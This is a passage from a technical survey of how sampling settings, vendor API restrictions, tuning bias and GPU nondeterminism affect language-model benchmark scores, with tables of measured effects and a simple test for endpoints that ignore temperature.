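Government institutes found a similar split between models in an agentic test. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave two unnamed models hacking puzzles, with ten attempts per task at each of five temperatures from 0.55 to 1.15. On the Intercode puzzles, Model E's average score was about 39% lower in relative terms at 1.15 than at 0.55. Model F was less sensitive to temperature and scored highest at 0.55.

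Model E made 142% more distinct tool calls at the highest temperature than at the lowest, while its score fell. Bjarnason and colleagues suggest that exploration can help an agent find a solution, but here the extra variety came mostly from unproductive attempts.

*Learning from Trials and Errors* (2026) reports that an agent acting in a physical environment performed best at a temperature above 1. Its success rate rose from 52.6% at temperature 0 to 60.0% at 1.25, and fell sharply at 1.75 and above. The agent generates several candidate actions and chooses among them, so it benefits from variety and can discard bad samples. An agent that carries out the first action it samples can't do this, so its best temperature may well differ.

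### Top-p and min-p

There is less evidence on top-p. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, varied both settings for nine small reasoning models on three sets of mathematics problems. They varied the temperature from 0 to 1 with top-p fixed at 0.9, then top-p from 0 to 1 with the temperature fixed at 0.8. Temperature changed scores by up to 15 points and top-p by up to 8, and higher values of both generally gave higher scores.

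The 8-point figure probably overstates how much choosing between common top-p values matters. A top-p near 0 amounts to greedy decoding, so scores from the low end of the sweep are of little use for estimating the difference between 0.95 and 1.

Chance also widens the range. One problem set has only 30 problems and another has 40, and Hochlehnert and colleagues report standard deviations of at least 5 points between runs. With a standard deviation of 5 points, the average of ten runs has a standard error of 1.6 points. If all eleven values of top-p were equally good, chance alone would put the highest average about 5 points above the lowest.

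Roush and colleagues tested agents more directly, running three Qwen3.5 models on SWE-bench Verified with a simple scaffold, mini-swe-agent. At a temperature of 1, they compared a top-p of 0.9 with no cut-off in five experiments of 50 or 100 tasks each. None showed a significant difference.

The five experiments together include 300 attempts per setting. In 62 cases, the task was solved under only one of the two settings, 32 times with sampling without a cut-off and 30 times with top-p. Sampling without a cut-off therefore scored 0.7 points higher overall, with a standard error of about 2.6. An effect of around 5 points in either direction is still possible, but these results give no reason to expect one.

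Top-p did help at the same temperature on LongProc, a benchmark that asks for long structured outputs, such as a table built from a web page. Across six models, scores averaged 29.1% with a top-p of 0.9 and 22.7% without it. In item-by-item comparisons, the top-p setting scored higher 361 times and lower 169 times, a difference too large to be explained by chance. One possible reason for the contrast with the coding test is that a coding agent can try again after seeing an error message, while nothing prompts a model to fix a wrong table entry. This is only a guess, since the two tests also used different models.

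La Rosa compared top-p and three other cut-offs with plain sampling on six models that had kept their accuracy, at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0. The largest gain in 96 comparisons was 3.3 points. After adjusting for the number of comparisons, a true gain of up to 9 points remains possible.

At higher temperatures the choice of cut-off matters a great deal. These are the shares of 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks that Roush and colleagues' smallest Qwen3.5 agent, with 9 billion parameters, solved under five rules:

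| Cut-off | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 0% | 0% |
| Top-k 50 | 37% | 3% | 0% |
| Top-p 0.9 | 36% | 1% | 0% |
| Min-p 0.1 | 35% | 50% | 16% |
| Top-nσ 1 | 36% | 45% | 51% |

Min-p here keeps tokens with at least a tenth of the most likely token's probability. Top-nσ keeps tokens whose logits lie within n standard deviations of the highest logit. Temperature divides every logit by the same number, so top-nσ keeps the same tokens at every temperature.

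Top-p failed here because the software applied temperature first, which weakens the cut-off as the temperature rises. In a separate writing test with ten models, the median number of tokens top-p kept rose from 2 at T = 1 to about 90,000 at T = 2, while min-p's median rose from 1 to 14.

One stray character can make an agent's command unreadable. At T = 1.5, agents using top-p averaged 6.6 malformed commands per attempt, compared with 0.08 for those using top-nσ. On part of LongProc, Roush and colleagues reversed the order of temperature and top-p, so that top-p chose its tokens before temperature flattened the distribution. This raised the score at T = 1.5 from 1% to 25%.

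The apparent benefit of a higher temperature with a strict enough cut-off did not hold up well on new tasks. In the table, the top-nσ score rises from 36% to 51% as temperature increases, but on 100 fresh tasks the same agent scored 46% at both T = 1 and T = 2.

Gemma-4-31B did not collapse at T = 1.5, solving between 49% and 55% of the tasks under every sampling rule. La Rosa notes that default temperatures typically lie between 0.6 and 1.0, so most evaluations stay well below the range where top-p failed badly.

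Min-p's inventors reported accuracy gains on GSM8K, using one model at temperatures of 1.5 and above. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) later reanalyzed the results, giving every sampler the same number of settings to try. According to La Rosa, min-p's gains were then indistinguishable from those of the other samplers.

Equal tuning matters because the highest of many noisy scores is partly due to luck. If each score has a standard error of 2 points, the highest score from ten equally good settings will exceed their true score by about 3 points on average.

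The 2026 study by Roush and colleagues shares three authors with the min-p paper, so some caution is warranted, although top-nσ, a rival method from another group, outperformed min-p in most of the study's high-temperature tests. At T = 1, min-p and top-p were practically tied on SWE-bench Verified. Min-p led by 4 points on the AIME and HMMT problems, but by less than 1 on the second set of mathematics problems. Min-p's advantage at high temperatures is therefore well supported for the models that collapse, but any advantage at ordinary temperatures is small or uncertain.

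### The measurements side by side

The last column shows the change, in percentage points, that chance alone would typically produce. For Bjarnason and colleagues, it comes from the run-to-run standard deviations. The other values are rough estimates, based mostly on the number of attempts.

| Source | Model | Task | Settings compared | Change in score | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bjarnason and colleagues | DeepSWE-preview | SWE-bench Verified, nano-agent | T = 1.0 to greedy | 31.4% to 20.4% | 0.4 |
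| Bjarnason and colleagues | DeepSWE-preview | SWE-bench Verified, R2E-Gym | T = 1.0 to greedy | 34.4% to 19.2% | 0.7 |
| Bjarnason and colleagues | Devstral-2 | SWE-bench Verified, nano-agent | T = 0.2 to greedy | 63.5% to 63.8% | 0.6 |
| Bjarnason and colleagues | Devstral-2 | SWE-bench Verified, R2E-Gym | T = 0.2 to greedy | 34.9% to 35.4% | 0.7 |
| Bjarnason and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | SWE-bench Verified, nano-agent | T = 0.6 to greedy | 16.4% to 16.4% | 0.4 |
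| Bjarnason and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | SWE-bench Verified, R2E-Gym | T = 0.6 to greedy | 23.9% to 22.3% | 0.7 |
| Mehta | Four models | HotpotQA, 20 questions | T = 0.7 to 0 | Between 0 and −2 points | Up to about 5 |
| Roush and colleagues | Six reasoning models | AIME and HMMT | T = 0.6 with top-p 0.95, to greedy | 42.4% to 30.6% | About 2 |
| La Rosa | Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU-Pro, 50 questions | T = 0.7 to 1.3 | −38 points | About 5 |
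| Seah and colleagues | Model E | Intercode | T = 0.55 to 1.15, top-p 1 | −39% in relative terms | Up to about 2.5 |
| Roush and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B | SWE-bench Verified, mini-swe-agent | T = 1 to 1.5, top-p 0.9 | 36% to 1% | About 5 |
| Roush and colleagues | Three Qwen3.5 models | SWE-bench Verified, mini-swe-agent | Top-p 0.9 to no cut-off, T = 1 | +0.7 points | 2.6 |
| Roush and colleagues | Six models | LongProc | Top-p 0.9 to no cut-off, T = 1 | 29.1% to 22.7% | Top-p won 361 of 530 disagreements |
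| Hochlehnert and colleagues | Nine reasoning models | Three sets of mathematics problems | Top-p from 0 to 1, T = 0.8 | Up to 8 points between best and worst | About 5 between best and worst on the small sets |

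## Choosing the settings and checking that the model used them

In one scaffold, greedy decoding lowered DeepSWE-preview's score on SWE-bench Verified by 15 points but did not lower Devstral-2's, so the choice of temperature can change which of two models scores higher. An evaluator can give every model the same settings, use the settings each model's developer recommends, or search for the settings that suit each model best. The vendors of many of the newest closed models no longer accept sampling settings, which leaves evaluators little to choose. Some services accept a setting and then ignore it, which is worse than returning an error because the evaluator may never notice.

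### The same settings for every model

The argument for using the same settings for every model is that a fair experiment changes one thing at a time. If every model runs at a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.95, nobody can accuse the evaluator of picking better settings for a favorite model. Another lab can repeat the test without looking up each model's settings, and evaluators can add a model to a leaderboard without choosing new ones.

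The trouble is that equal temperatures are not equal conditions. Temperature divides the logits, and models differ in how far apart their logits are. Suppose model B gives every token exactly twice the logit that model A gives it. At T = 1, B's probability for token i is

exp(2z_i) / Σ_j exp(2z_j)

where z_i is A's logit. This is also what A produces at T = 0.5. Running both models at T = 1 therefore amounts to running one model at two different temperatures. Real models don't differ by a single constant factor, but training can make a model's distributions sharper or flatter, and a shared temperature does nothing to correct for that.

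Running models at a shared setting can reverse their ranking. In the R2E-Gym scaffold, DeepSWE-preview scored higher than Qwen3-32B at the recommended temperatures but lower when both ran at temperature 0.

Fixed settings make more sense when only the prompt or the scaffold changes. The same model then produces the logits in both runs being compared, so the evaluator only has to avoid settings at which that model breaks down.

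### The settings each developer recommends

A developer knows how it trained its model and has probably tried more settings than an outside evaluator can. Many users will run the model at the developer's recommended values, so a score at those values reflects the performance they get. Using the recommended values also keeps evaluators from choosing settings after seeing the results, which removes one way they could fool themselves.

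However, a developer may have chosen its recommended settings for conversation, or for a scaffold that the evaluator doesn't use. The score then depends on how good the recommendation is as well as how good the model is. That seems acceptable for estimating what a user will experience, but less so for measuring what the model is capable of.

A developer may also have picked the values because they gave the best results on the same benchmark. If an outsider reruns the benchmark with the same values, that removes the luck in the developer's score but not any advantage from values that happen to suit those tasks.

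Some models come without recommended settings, so the evaluator falls back on the endpoint's defaults. These can differ even between one company's models. Moonshot AI lists a default temperature of 0.6 for its Kimi K2 models, 1.0 for the K2 models that reason at length, and 0.0 for its older moonshot-v1 series. An evaluator who omits the temperature from every request therefore tests these models at three different temperatures.

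### Settings tuned for each model

A badly chosen setting makes a capability evaluation understate what a model can do. This matters especially when testing whether a model can carry out a dangerous task, because a determined misuser can tune the settings too. Tuning the settings separately for each model comes closest to measuring its best achievable performance.

Tuning the settings for each model takes many runs. Trying five settings on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified takes 2,500 attempts per model. It is also easy to accidentally tune one model more than another, and a method's apparent advantage can vanish once every competing method gets the same number of tries, as happened with min-p. Equal tuning budgets fix this problem, but not the bias that arises when the evaluator tunes on the test itself.

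Suppose a model's expected score is 40% at each of five settings, so tuning can't raise it. The evaluator runs the benchmark once at each setting, with a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points. The scores might be 38.4%, 39.2%, 39.9%, 40.6% and 41.7%. The evaluator picks the last setting and reports 41.7%.

If the noise follows a normal distribution, the highest of five such scores lies on average 1.163 standard deviations above the true value, which gives a bias of

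1.163 × 1.5 ≈ 1.7 points

The bias grows with the number of settings, but slowly:

| Equally good settings tried | Average excess, in standard deviations | Bias if the standard deviation is 1.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.8 |

A gap of 1.7 points can skew a comparison between models. Suppose a second model is exactly as good as the tuned model but gets only one run. Each of the six scores is equally likely to be the highest, and five of them belong to the tuned model, so it wins five times out of six.

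The bias is largest when the settings make no difference, so it would be largest for a model like Devstral-2, whose score barely changed between the two temperatures tested. If one of the five settings is truly 5 points better than the rest, the evaluator will almost always pick it, and its score will be too high by less than a tenth of a point on average.

One remedy is to rerun the benchmark at the setting that scored highest and report only the new score. This removes the effect of any random variation that raised that setting's first score. The new score may still be higher than the setting would get on other tasks of the same kind, because the setting may suit these particular tasks unusually well.

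Tuning on separate tasks deals with both problems. An evaluator could draw 100 of the 500 tasks at random, choose the setting on those, and report the score on the other 400. Testing five settings on 100 tasks takes 500 attempts, the same number as one run of the full benchmark. Fresh tasks help check whether a gain holds up. Roush and colleagues' smallest Qwen3.5 agent appeared to gain from a higher temperature under the top-nσ cut-off, but the gain disappeared on 100 new tasks.

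A small tuning set gives noisier scores. A standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks becomes about 3.4 points on 100. If two settings are truly 2 points apart and each is run once on those 100 tasks, the worse one will score higher about a third of the time. The final score is still an unbiased estimate for the chosen setting, but that setting may not be the best.

### What the endpoints now accept

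All of this assumes that the evaluator can set the temperature. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, that model accepts temperature and top-p only when its reasoning effort (the vendor's control over how much a model thinks before it answers or acts) is "none". A request that includes temperature or top-p fails at any other effort, and always fails on the older GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano.

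OpenAI kept this rule for the next generation but removed the exception for its strongest models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* explains that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol have no "none" effort level, so no request can set their temperature. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna still have that level. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, an entry in a business directory, reports that the API for this newer model rejects an effort of "none". If that is correct and OpenAI has kept the GPT-6 rule, no request can set this model's temperature either.

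Starting with Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Google's API accepts requests that set temperature, top-p or top-k but ignores the values. Google announced that later generations would return an error. Gemini 4 should therefore reject the settings, although Google made the announcement with the earlier models. A single request is enough to check. Google suggests that users who want more predictable output write a system instruction with explicit rules. This may make the answers more alike, but it does not replace greedy decoding.

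According to Anthropic's migration guide, Claude Opus 4.7 and later models, including Opus 5, return an error if a request sets temperature, top-p or top-k to anything but the default. The same rule applies to Claude Sonnet 5. Most libraries for calling the API still define the three fields, so a program that sets a temperature can pass every local check and fail only when the API receives the request. From version 1.0 on, Anthropic's Python library instead raises an error before it sends the request. Anthropic adds that a temperature of 0 never guaranteed identical outputs on its earlier models, so losing the setting affects reproducibility less than evaluators may think.

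The Claude Fable models follow much the same rule. According to AWS's *Claude Fable 5*, Amazon's cloud service accepts a temperature of 1.0 or none at all, and a top-p of at least 0.99 but below 1. For the next version, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*, top-p must be exactly 0.99 or unset, and a request cannot set both temperature and top-p. LiteLLM, whose software passes requests to many vendors' models, also reports that non-default values cause an error on Fable 5.1. These rules suggest that the Fable models run at a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of about 0.99. Claude Fable 5.2 probably works the same way, since Anthropic says the restriction applies to later models in general, but an evaluator should confirm this with a test request.

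Moonshot AI also fixes the temperature and top-p on its Kimi K2.5 endpoint, with top-p set to 0.95.

### What closed settings do to the three policies

Evaluators have traditionally set the temperature to 0 for every model, but most of the leading closed models no longer support this. Some OpenAI models still do if their reasoning is turned off, which is likely to change the score far more than the temperature does. A leaderboard that required temperature 0 would have to leave out GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, and it would have to test GPT-6.1 Terra without reasoning, which few people would choose for hard problems.

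A temperature of 1.0 for every model is a more realistic version of the policy. AWS lists this value for the Fable models, and evaluators can set it on any open model. However, OpenAI tells developers to remove the settings from requests to GPT-6 without giving the values that apply instead, so nobody outside the company can confirm that the models on such a leaderboard share a temperature. Some open models would also run well above their recommended temperature, which is 0.2 for Devstral-2 and 0.6 for Qwen3-32B.

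An evaluator who tunes the temperature of an open model and compares the result with a closed model at its default gives the open model an advantage. The closed model's developer may have done its own tuning before release, which would offset some of this advantage, but an outsider can't tell how much.

The developers' settings are therefore the most practical basis for comparisons that include closed models, since those models run at whatever settings their vendors chose. Open models in the same comparison should run at the settings their developers recommend. For open models, fixed settings are still useful for testing a scaffold, and tuned settings for estimating the most a model can do.

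### Reasoning effort and the other remaining controls

Where vendors don't let users change the sampling settings, reasoning effort is usually the most important control left. It changes how much the model thinks rather than how software draws each token, but evaluators have the same choice of whether to fix it, accept the default or tune it.

If a request doesn't specify effort, the model uses its default, which can differ between versions. Claude Opus 5 defaults to high effort, but Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* gives medium as the default for the newer model. An evaluator who leaves effort unset and changes only the model's name in the code therefore compares one model at high effort with another at medium. The table lists the rules and defaults for several models.

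| Model | Temperature and top-p | Effort if the request omits it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Accepted only at effort "none" | None |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Not accepted | Medium |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | Accepted only at effort "none" | Medium |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Ignored | Medium |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Ignored | Minimal |
| Claude Opus 5 | Error unless default | High |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Error unless default | Medium |
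| Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS | Temperature 1.0 or unset; top-p 0.99 or unset | High |

Setting every model to "high" effort doesn't make the conditions equal. At the same effort level, Opus 5.5 tends to think more per turn than Opus 5, especially at the two highest levels. Anthropic also changed the number of tokens behind each level between Opus 4.7 and Opus 5. Labels that change between versions of one vendor's model are very unlikely to mean the same thing across vendors. An evaluator who wants comparable conditions could run each model at several levels and compare scores at similar token use or cost.

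Anthropic advises users to retest the effort levels on their own evaluations whenever they change models. This is good advice, but it is a form of tuning. Claude Opus 5 has five levels (low, medium, high, xhigh and max), and choosing the best of five single runs on the test itself risks the same bias as choosing among five temperatures. The bias will usually be smaller, because the levels are unlikely to be equally good. The top level isn't always the best, though, and Anthropic warns that max can bring diminishing returns and lead the model to overthink simpler tasks.

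A default can also determine whether the model reasons at all. If a request doesn't mention thinking, Claude Opus 4.8 answers without it, while Claude Opus 5 thinks first. Users can turn thinking off in Opus 5 at high effort or below, but they can't turn it off in Opus 5.5 at any level. The same code can therefore test one model with thinking and another without it, and the difference in their scores will look like progress between versions.

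Token limits matter more as models think longer. On Anthropic's endpoint, the maximum number of output tokens is a hard limit on thinking and visible text combined, and the model isn't told what it is. Anthropic recommends starting at 64,000 tokens for the two highest effort levels. The same text can take up to about 35% more tokens on Opus 4.7 and later models than on earlier ones, because Anthropic changed the tokenizer. A limit that was high enough for Opus 4.6 may therefore cut off these later models mid-solution, and the grader will count that as a failure.

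Anthropic also offers a task budget, an advisory limit that covers the whole trajectory and is visible to the model. A tight budget can make the model less thorough, so Anthropic recommends not setting a budget for open-ended agentic tasks where quality matters more than speed. Capability evaluations mostly fit that description.

Anthropic's safety classifiers can decline a request to Opus 5, and users can choose to have declined requests sent automatically to another model. For cybersecurity requests, that can be the older Opus 4.8. In an evaluation, this mixes two models' results under one name, so an evaluator should leave the feature off or count the affected attempts separately.

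### Settings that silently fail

Requests often pass through a gateway, a service that forwards them to many vendors' models, and gateways may handle settings the vendor doesn't let users change differently from the vendor itself. OpenRouter, a widely used gateway, states that it silently ignores temperature, top-p and top-k for Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic's own endpoint would reject the same request if the values weren't the defaults, and the error would alert the evaluator to the problem. An evaluator who sent temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1 through OpenRouter would get three scores from identical settings and might conclude that temperature barely affects Opus 4.7.

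The effort setting can fail in the same way. Until June 22, 2026, OpenRouter ignored its main effort setting for Claude 4.6 and newer models, so anyone who used it to compare effort levels on those models was comparing runs at the same level. OpenRouter also lowers the setting when a model lacks the requested level, so a request for "xhigh" on an older Claude model runs at "high". OpenRouter's verbosity setting also controls Anthropic's effort level, and it overrides the main effort setting if a request contains both.

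Two routes to the same model sometimes handle a temperature setting differently. APIYI, a company that resells access to models, tested GPT-6 Astra over three routes. The two official ones, through OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure, rejected a request that contained a temperature. An unofficial route accepted the temperature but ignored it.

GPT-5.2's reasoning effort defaults to "none", so a request that sets temperature to 0 without specifying effort succeeds. The temperature takes effect, but the model doesn't reason, and the evaluator may publish a low score without knowing why. A poster on OpenAI's developer forum, in *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models*, reports that GPT-5.4 also accepts such a request but GPT-5.5 rejects it, because the default effort changed between them.

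Software can also add a setting that the user never asked for. In *Top_p problem when running gpt-5.2 API*, another thread on the forum, a user kept getting an error about top-p although neither the script nor the prompt included that setting. Another poster traced the error to one way of loading saved prompts. The safest record of an evaluation's settings is therefore a log of the requests the evaluator's software sent, since the configuration file may not match them.

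### Two puzzles in one study

In Mehta's study of agents on HotpotQA, Gemini 3 Pro repeated the same sequence of actions in more than 99% of its runs at a temperature of 0.7. Mehta concluded that the endpoint silently failed to apply the temperature fully unless the request also set top-p below 1. With top-p at 0.95, the model produced an average of 3.2 distinct sequences per question over ten runs.

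This is good evidence that the endpoint was at fault. Lowering top-p can only remove candidate tokens, so on its own it should make the runs more alike. Instead, they became much more varied, which makes sense if the new value caused the endpoint to start applying the temperature. Without the check, the study would have reported near-greedy results labeled T = 0.7.

Mehta's results for GPT-5 at temperatures of 0, 0.3 and 0.7 are harder to explain, because OpenAI states that GPT-5 returns an error if a request includes a temperature. The description of the experiment doesn't specify which endpoint handled the requests. A gateway may have dropped the setting, or the experiment may have used the chat version of GPT-5, which doesn't reason at length. That version accepts temperature and top-p, according to *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a forum thread in which developers compiled a table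 of what each OpenAI model allows.

Mehta counted how many distinct action sequences each model produced in five attempts at a question, and the averages offer a clue:

| Model | T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.3 | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (with top-p 0.95) | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |

GPT-5's three counts range only from 1.4 to 1.6. With 20 questions, that spread could easily be chance, as it would be if the endpoint had ignored the temperature, but it could also be a small real effect. Llama's count at temperature 0 shows that greedy decoding doesn't always produce identical runs, so GPT-5's 1.4 doesn't prove that the endpoint ignored the setting. Until someone identifies the endpoint, GPT-5's nearly flat accuracy in this study is weak evidence that temperature doesn't matter for it.

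### A test for ignored settings

A simple test can catch most of these failures before an evaluation starts. The evaluator picks a prompt with many possible short answers, such as a request to invent a name for a town, and sends it 20 times at temperature 0 and 20 times at the planned temperature. Each request starts a new conversation, and everything else stays the same. The evaluator then counts the distinct answers in each group.

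| At temperature 0 | At the planned temperature | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| One or a few | Many | The endpoint applies the temperature |
| Many | Many | The endpoint ignores the temperature |
| One or a few | One or a few | The endpoint ignores it, a cache returns stored answers, or the prompt has one dominant answer |

The prompt has to leave the model real freedom. Suppose the endpoint ignores the temperature and the model gives its favorite answer 60% of the time. Twenty identical answers then have a probability of only

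0.6^20 ≈ 0.00004

so if they appear at temperature 0, the setting almost certainly took effect. If the favorite answer has a probability of 0.95, the chance of 20 identical answers is 36% even when the endpoint ignores the setting, and the test shows very little. A request for the capital of France would be useless.

Outputs can vary a little even at temperature 0, so an evaluator should compare the two counts rather than require exactly one answer there. Short answers work better than long ones because a longer text has more places for small differences to appear.

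The same method works for top-p. With the temperature at 1, a top-p of 0.01 leaves only the most likely token at almost every step, so there should be only one or a few distinct answers. If the answers stay as varied as at a top-p of 0.95, the endpoint isn't applying the setting. The test can't easily distinguish 0.95 from 1, because the two differ only in rare tokens. It also doesn't show whether the software applies top-p before or after temperature.

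Counting distinct answers shows that a temperature has some effect, but not that the endpoint uses the right value. If the model answers without reasoning first, the evaluator can run a stricter test by asking it for one of two words, such as "heads" or "tails", with top-p left at 1. If the model picks "heads" 73% of the time at T = 1, the odds are 2.7 to 1. Halving the temperature squares the odds, to 7.3 to 1, so at T = 0.5 the share should rise to 88%. With 200 requests at each temperature, the difference between the two shares has a standard error of about 4 points, so a rise of 15 points would stand out.

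For reasoning effort, the number of reasoning tokens is more informative than the text of the answers. In APIYI's test of GPT-6 Astra, requests for "max" effort through OpenAI used 278 to 379 reasoning tokens, compared with 246 at "xhigh". Through Azure they used 342 to 516, compared with 320. The unofficial route showed no difference between the two levels. An evaluator couldn't have told the routes apart by the effort label, because all three labelled every response to a "max" request "xhigh". The numbers are rough, since they come from a handful of requests by a company that sells access to the model, but anyone can repeat the comparison in a few minutes.

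Test requests for any setting should go through the same scaffold, code library and gateway as the evaluation, since any of them can drop or replace a value. A test from last month may also be out of date. OpenRouter's change in June 2026 meant a request with an unchanged effort setting could start to behave differently from one day to the next.

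## Why identical runs give different scores

Scores can differ between runs even when an evaluator has confirmed that every request used the right settings. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of 12 combinations of model, scaffold and temperature ten times on SWE-bench Verified. Within a combination, the best run beat the worst by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the standard deviation across runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points. Scores varied even in the six combinations that used a temperature of 0.

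### Ranges and standard deviations

The gap between the best and worst run is easy to picture, but it grows with the number of runs. Another run can set a new best or worst score, and it can never narrow the gap. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average range is:

| Number of runs | Average range, in standard deviations | Average range if the standard deviation is 1.5 points |
|---|---|---|
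| 2 | 1.13 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 1.69 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 2.33 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 3.08 | 4.6 |
| 20 | 3.73 | 5.6 |
| 100 | 5.02 | 7.5 |

The range of scores tends to grow with the number of runs, so a range of 2.5 points from three runs and one of 5.6 points from twenty may come from equally noisy evaluations. The standard deviation is the better figure to compare because it estimates the same quantity however many runs there are. For ten runs, the expected range is about 3.08 times the standard deviation. The standard deviations of 0.7 and 1.8 points that Bjarnason and colleagues found therefore imply ranges of about 2.2 and 5.5 points, close to the ranges they observed.

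A standard deviation from very few runs is unreliable. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), in which agents try to make programs run faster, reports standard deviations from 0.6 to 3.9 points for eight agents with three runs each. Three runs each would often produce estimates that far apart even if all eight agents had the same true standard deviation of about 2.4 points, so the roughly sevenfold difference doesn't establish that some agents are more erratic than others. *EvoWeb* (2026), which also repeated its evaluation three times, describes its standard deviations as "coarse estimates".

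Five runs are also a small sample. *cua-speedrun* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra five times on 50 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a computer. The mean score was 90.8% and the standard deviation was 1.8 points, although 48 of the 50 tasks received the same credit in every run. The published figures are consistent with four identical scores and a fifth run that failed two more tasks, lowering its score by 4 points. In that case, the standard deviation without the fifth run would have been zero.

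Only tasks that a model sometimes solves and sometimes fails add to the spread in scores. *AgentLens* (2026) ran GLM-5.1 five times on 32 coding scenarios. The model passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. A model for which a benchmark is very easy or very hard will therefore have steadier scores than one for which many of the tasks are borderline.

### How rounding changes a token

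Scores vary at temperature 0 even though greedy decoding involves no random draw. The variation starts with rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum depends on the order of the additions.

Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. If it works from left to right, 100 + 0.4 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100. The next two additions round the same way, so the total is 100. If it adds the numbers in pairs, the first pair gives 100 and the second gives 0.8. Adding these gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. The exact answer is 101.2.

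A model computes its logits from an enormous number of such sums, so changing their order can change the logits slightly. Researchers disagree about why the order changes. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) points to the many threads that a GPU runs in parallel, whose execution order can vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI developer Thinking Machines Lab, quotes this explanation and argues that it misses the main cause. The company repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, and every result was identical to the last bit. It also says that the calculations a model uses to produce text don't normally depend on which part of the GPU finishes first.

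According to Thinking Machines Lab, the main cause is batching. A server processes several requests at once to save time, and the batch size depends on how many requests arrive together. The batch size affects how the GPU divides up its sums.

*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a two-processor GPU that must add four numbers, a, b, c and d, for each request. With only one request, the GPU splits the sum so that both processors have work, and computes (a + b) + (c + d). With four requests, each processor can handle whole requests by itself, adding a + b + c + d from left to right. The same request can therefore get a slightly different result because other requests arrived at the same time.

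An evaluator who runs a model on a private server has this problem too, because a benchmark run usually sends many tasks in parallel and the batch size changes whenever one finishes or waits for a tool.

These rounding differences are tiny, and most have no effect on the text. But when two tokens are nearly tied for first place, they can change which one the model picks. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, so greedy decoding picked "know". In another run, under a different hardware or batch setup, "have" had 46.65% and "know" had 46.64%, so greedy decoding picked "have".

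The size of that change is revealing. The gap between the two logits in the first run was

ln(49.75 / 43.91) ≈ 0.125

The model's calculations used BF16, a common 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. Between 16 and 32, neighboring BF16 numbers are 0.125 apart. If the logits were in that range, rounding one of them to the next value could turn one token's clear lead into a tie.

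Thinking Machines Lab measured how often such flips occur. It sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature 0, with 1,000 tokens per answer. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the answers were the same for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

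### From different tokens to different scores

Yuan and colleagues tested how much hardware and batch size affect benchmark scores. They ran four models with greedy decoding under 12 setups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 setups.

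No other combination of model and benchmark in the study varied as much across the 12 setups. AIME's small size helps explain this, because each problem is worth 3.3 points. On the larger sets of mathematics and coding problems, the standard deviations in BF16 were between 0.4 and 2.3 points. The study's standard deviations measure variation between setups, so they may not match the variation between repeated runs on one server.

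The two reasoning models in the study generally varied more than the two that answer directly. Reasoning models write much longer responses, so they have more chances to reach a near-tie between possible next tokens. Similarly, an agent on a long trajectory has more chances to make an error that fails the task.

### What it costs to get identical outputs

One solution is to calculate with more digits. FP32, a 32-bit format, has 16 more bits of precision than BF16, so its rounding errors are about 65,000 times smaller and rarely large enough to change which token the model picks. With FP32, the 7-billion-parameter model got the same AIME score under all 12 setups. But FP32 doubles memory use and running time, according to Yuan and colleagues. They propose LayerCast, which stores the model's weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each calculation. In their tests, it was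 nearly as stable as FP32 and used 34% less memory.

Another solution is to use batch-invariant software, which adds the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab switched to it, all 1,000 answers about Feynman came out identical. But it was slower. A test job with a small Qwen3 model took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

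Later versions are faster, but the reported slowdowns vary widely. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang, an open-source program for serving models. Zhao and colleagues found that batch-invariant software could cut the amount of text a server produces by up to 74%, and they propose a method with less overhead that pads every batch to the same size. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports "minimal performance overhead" for software DeepSeek designed around its own model.

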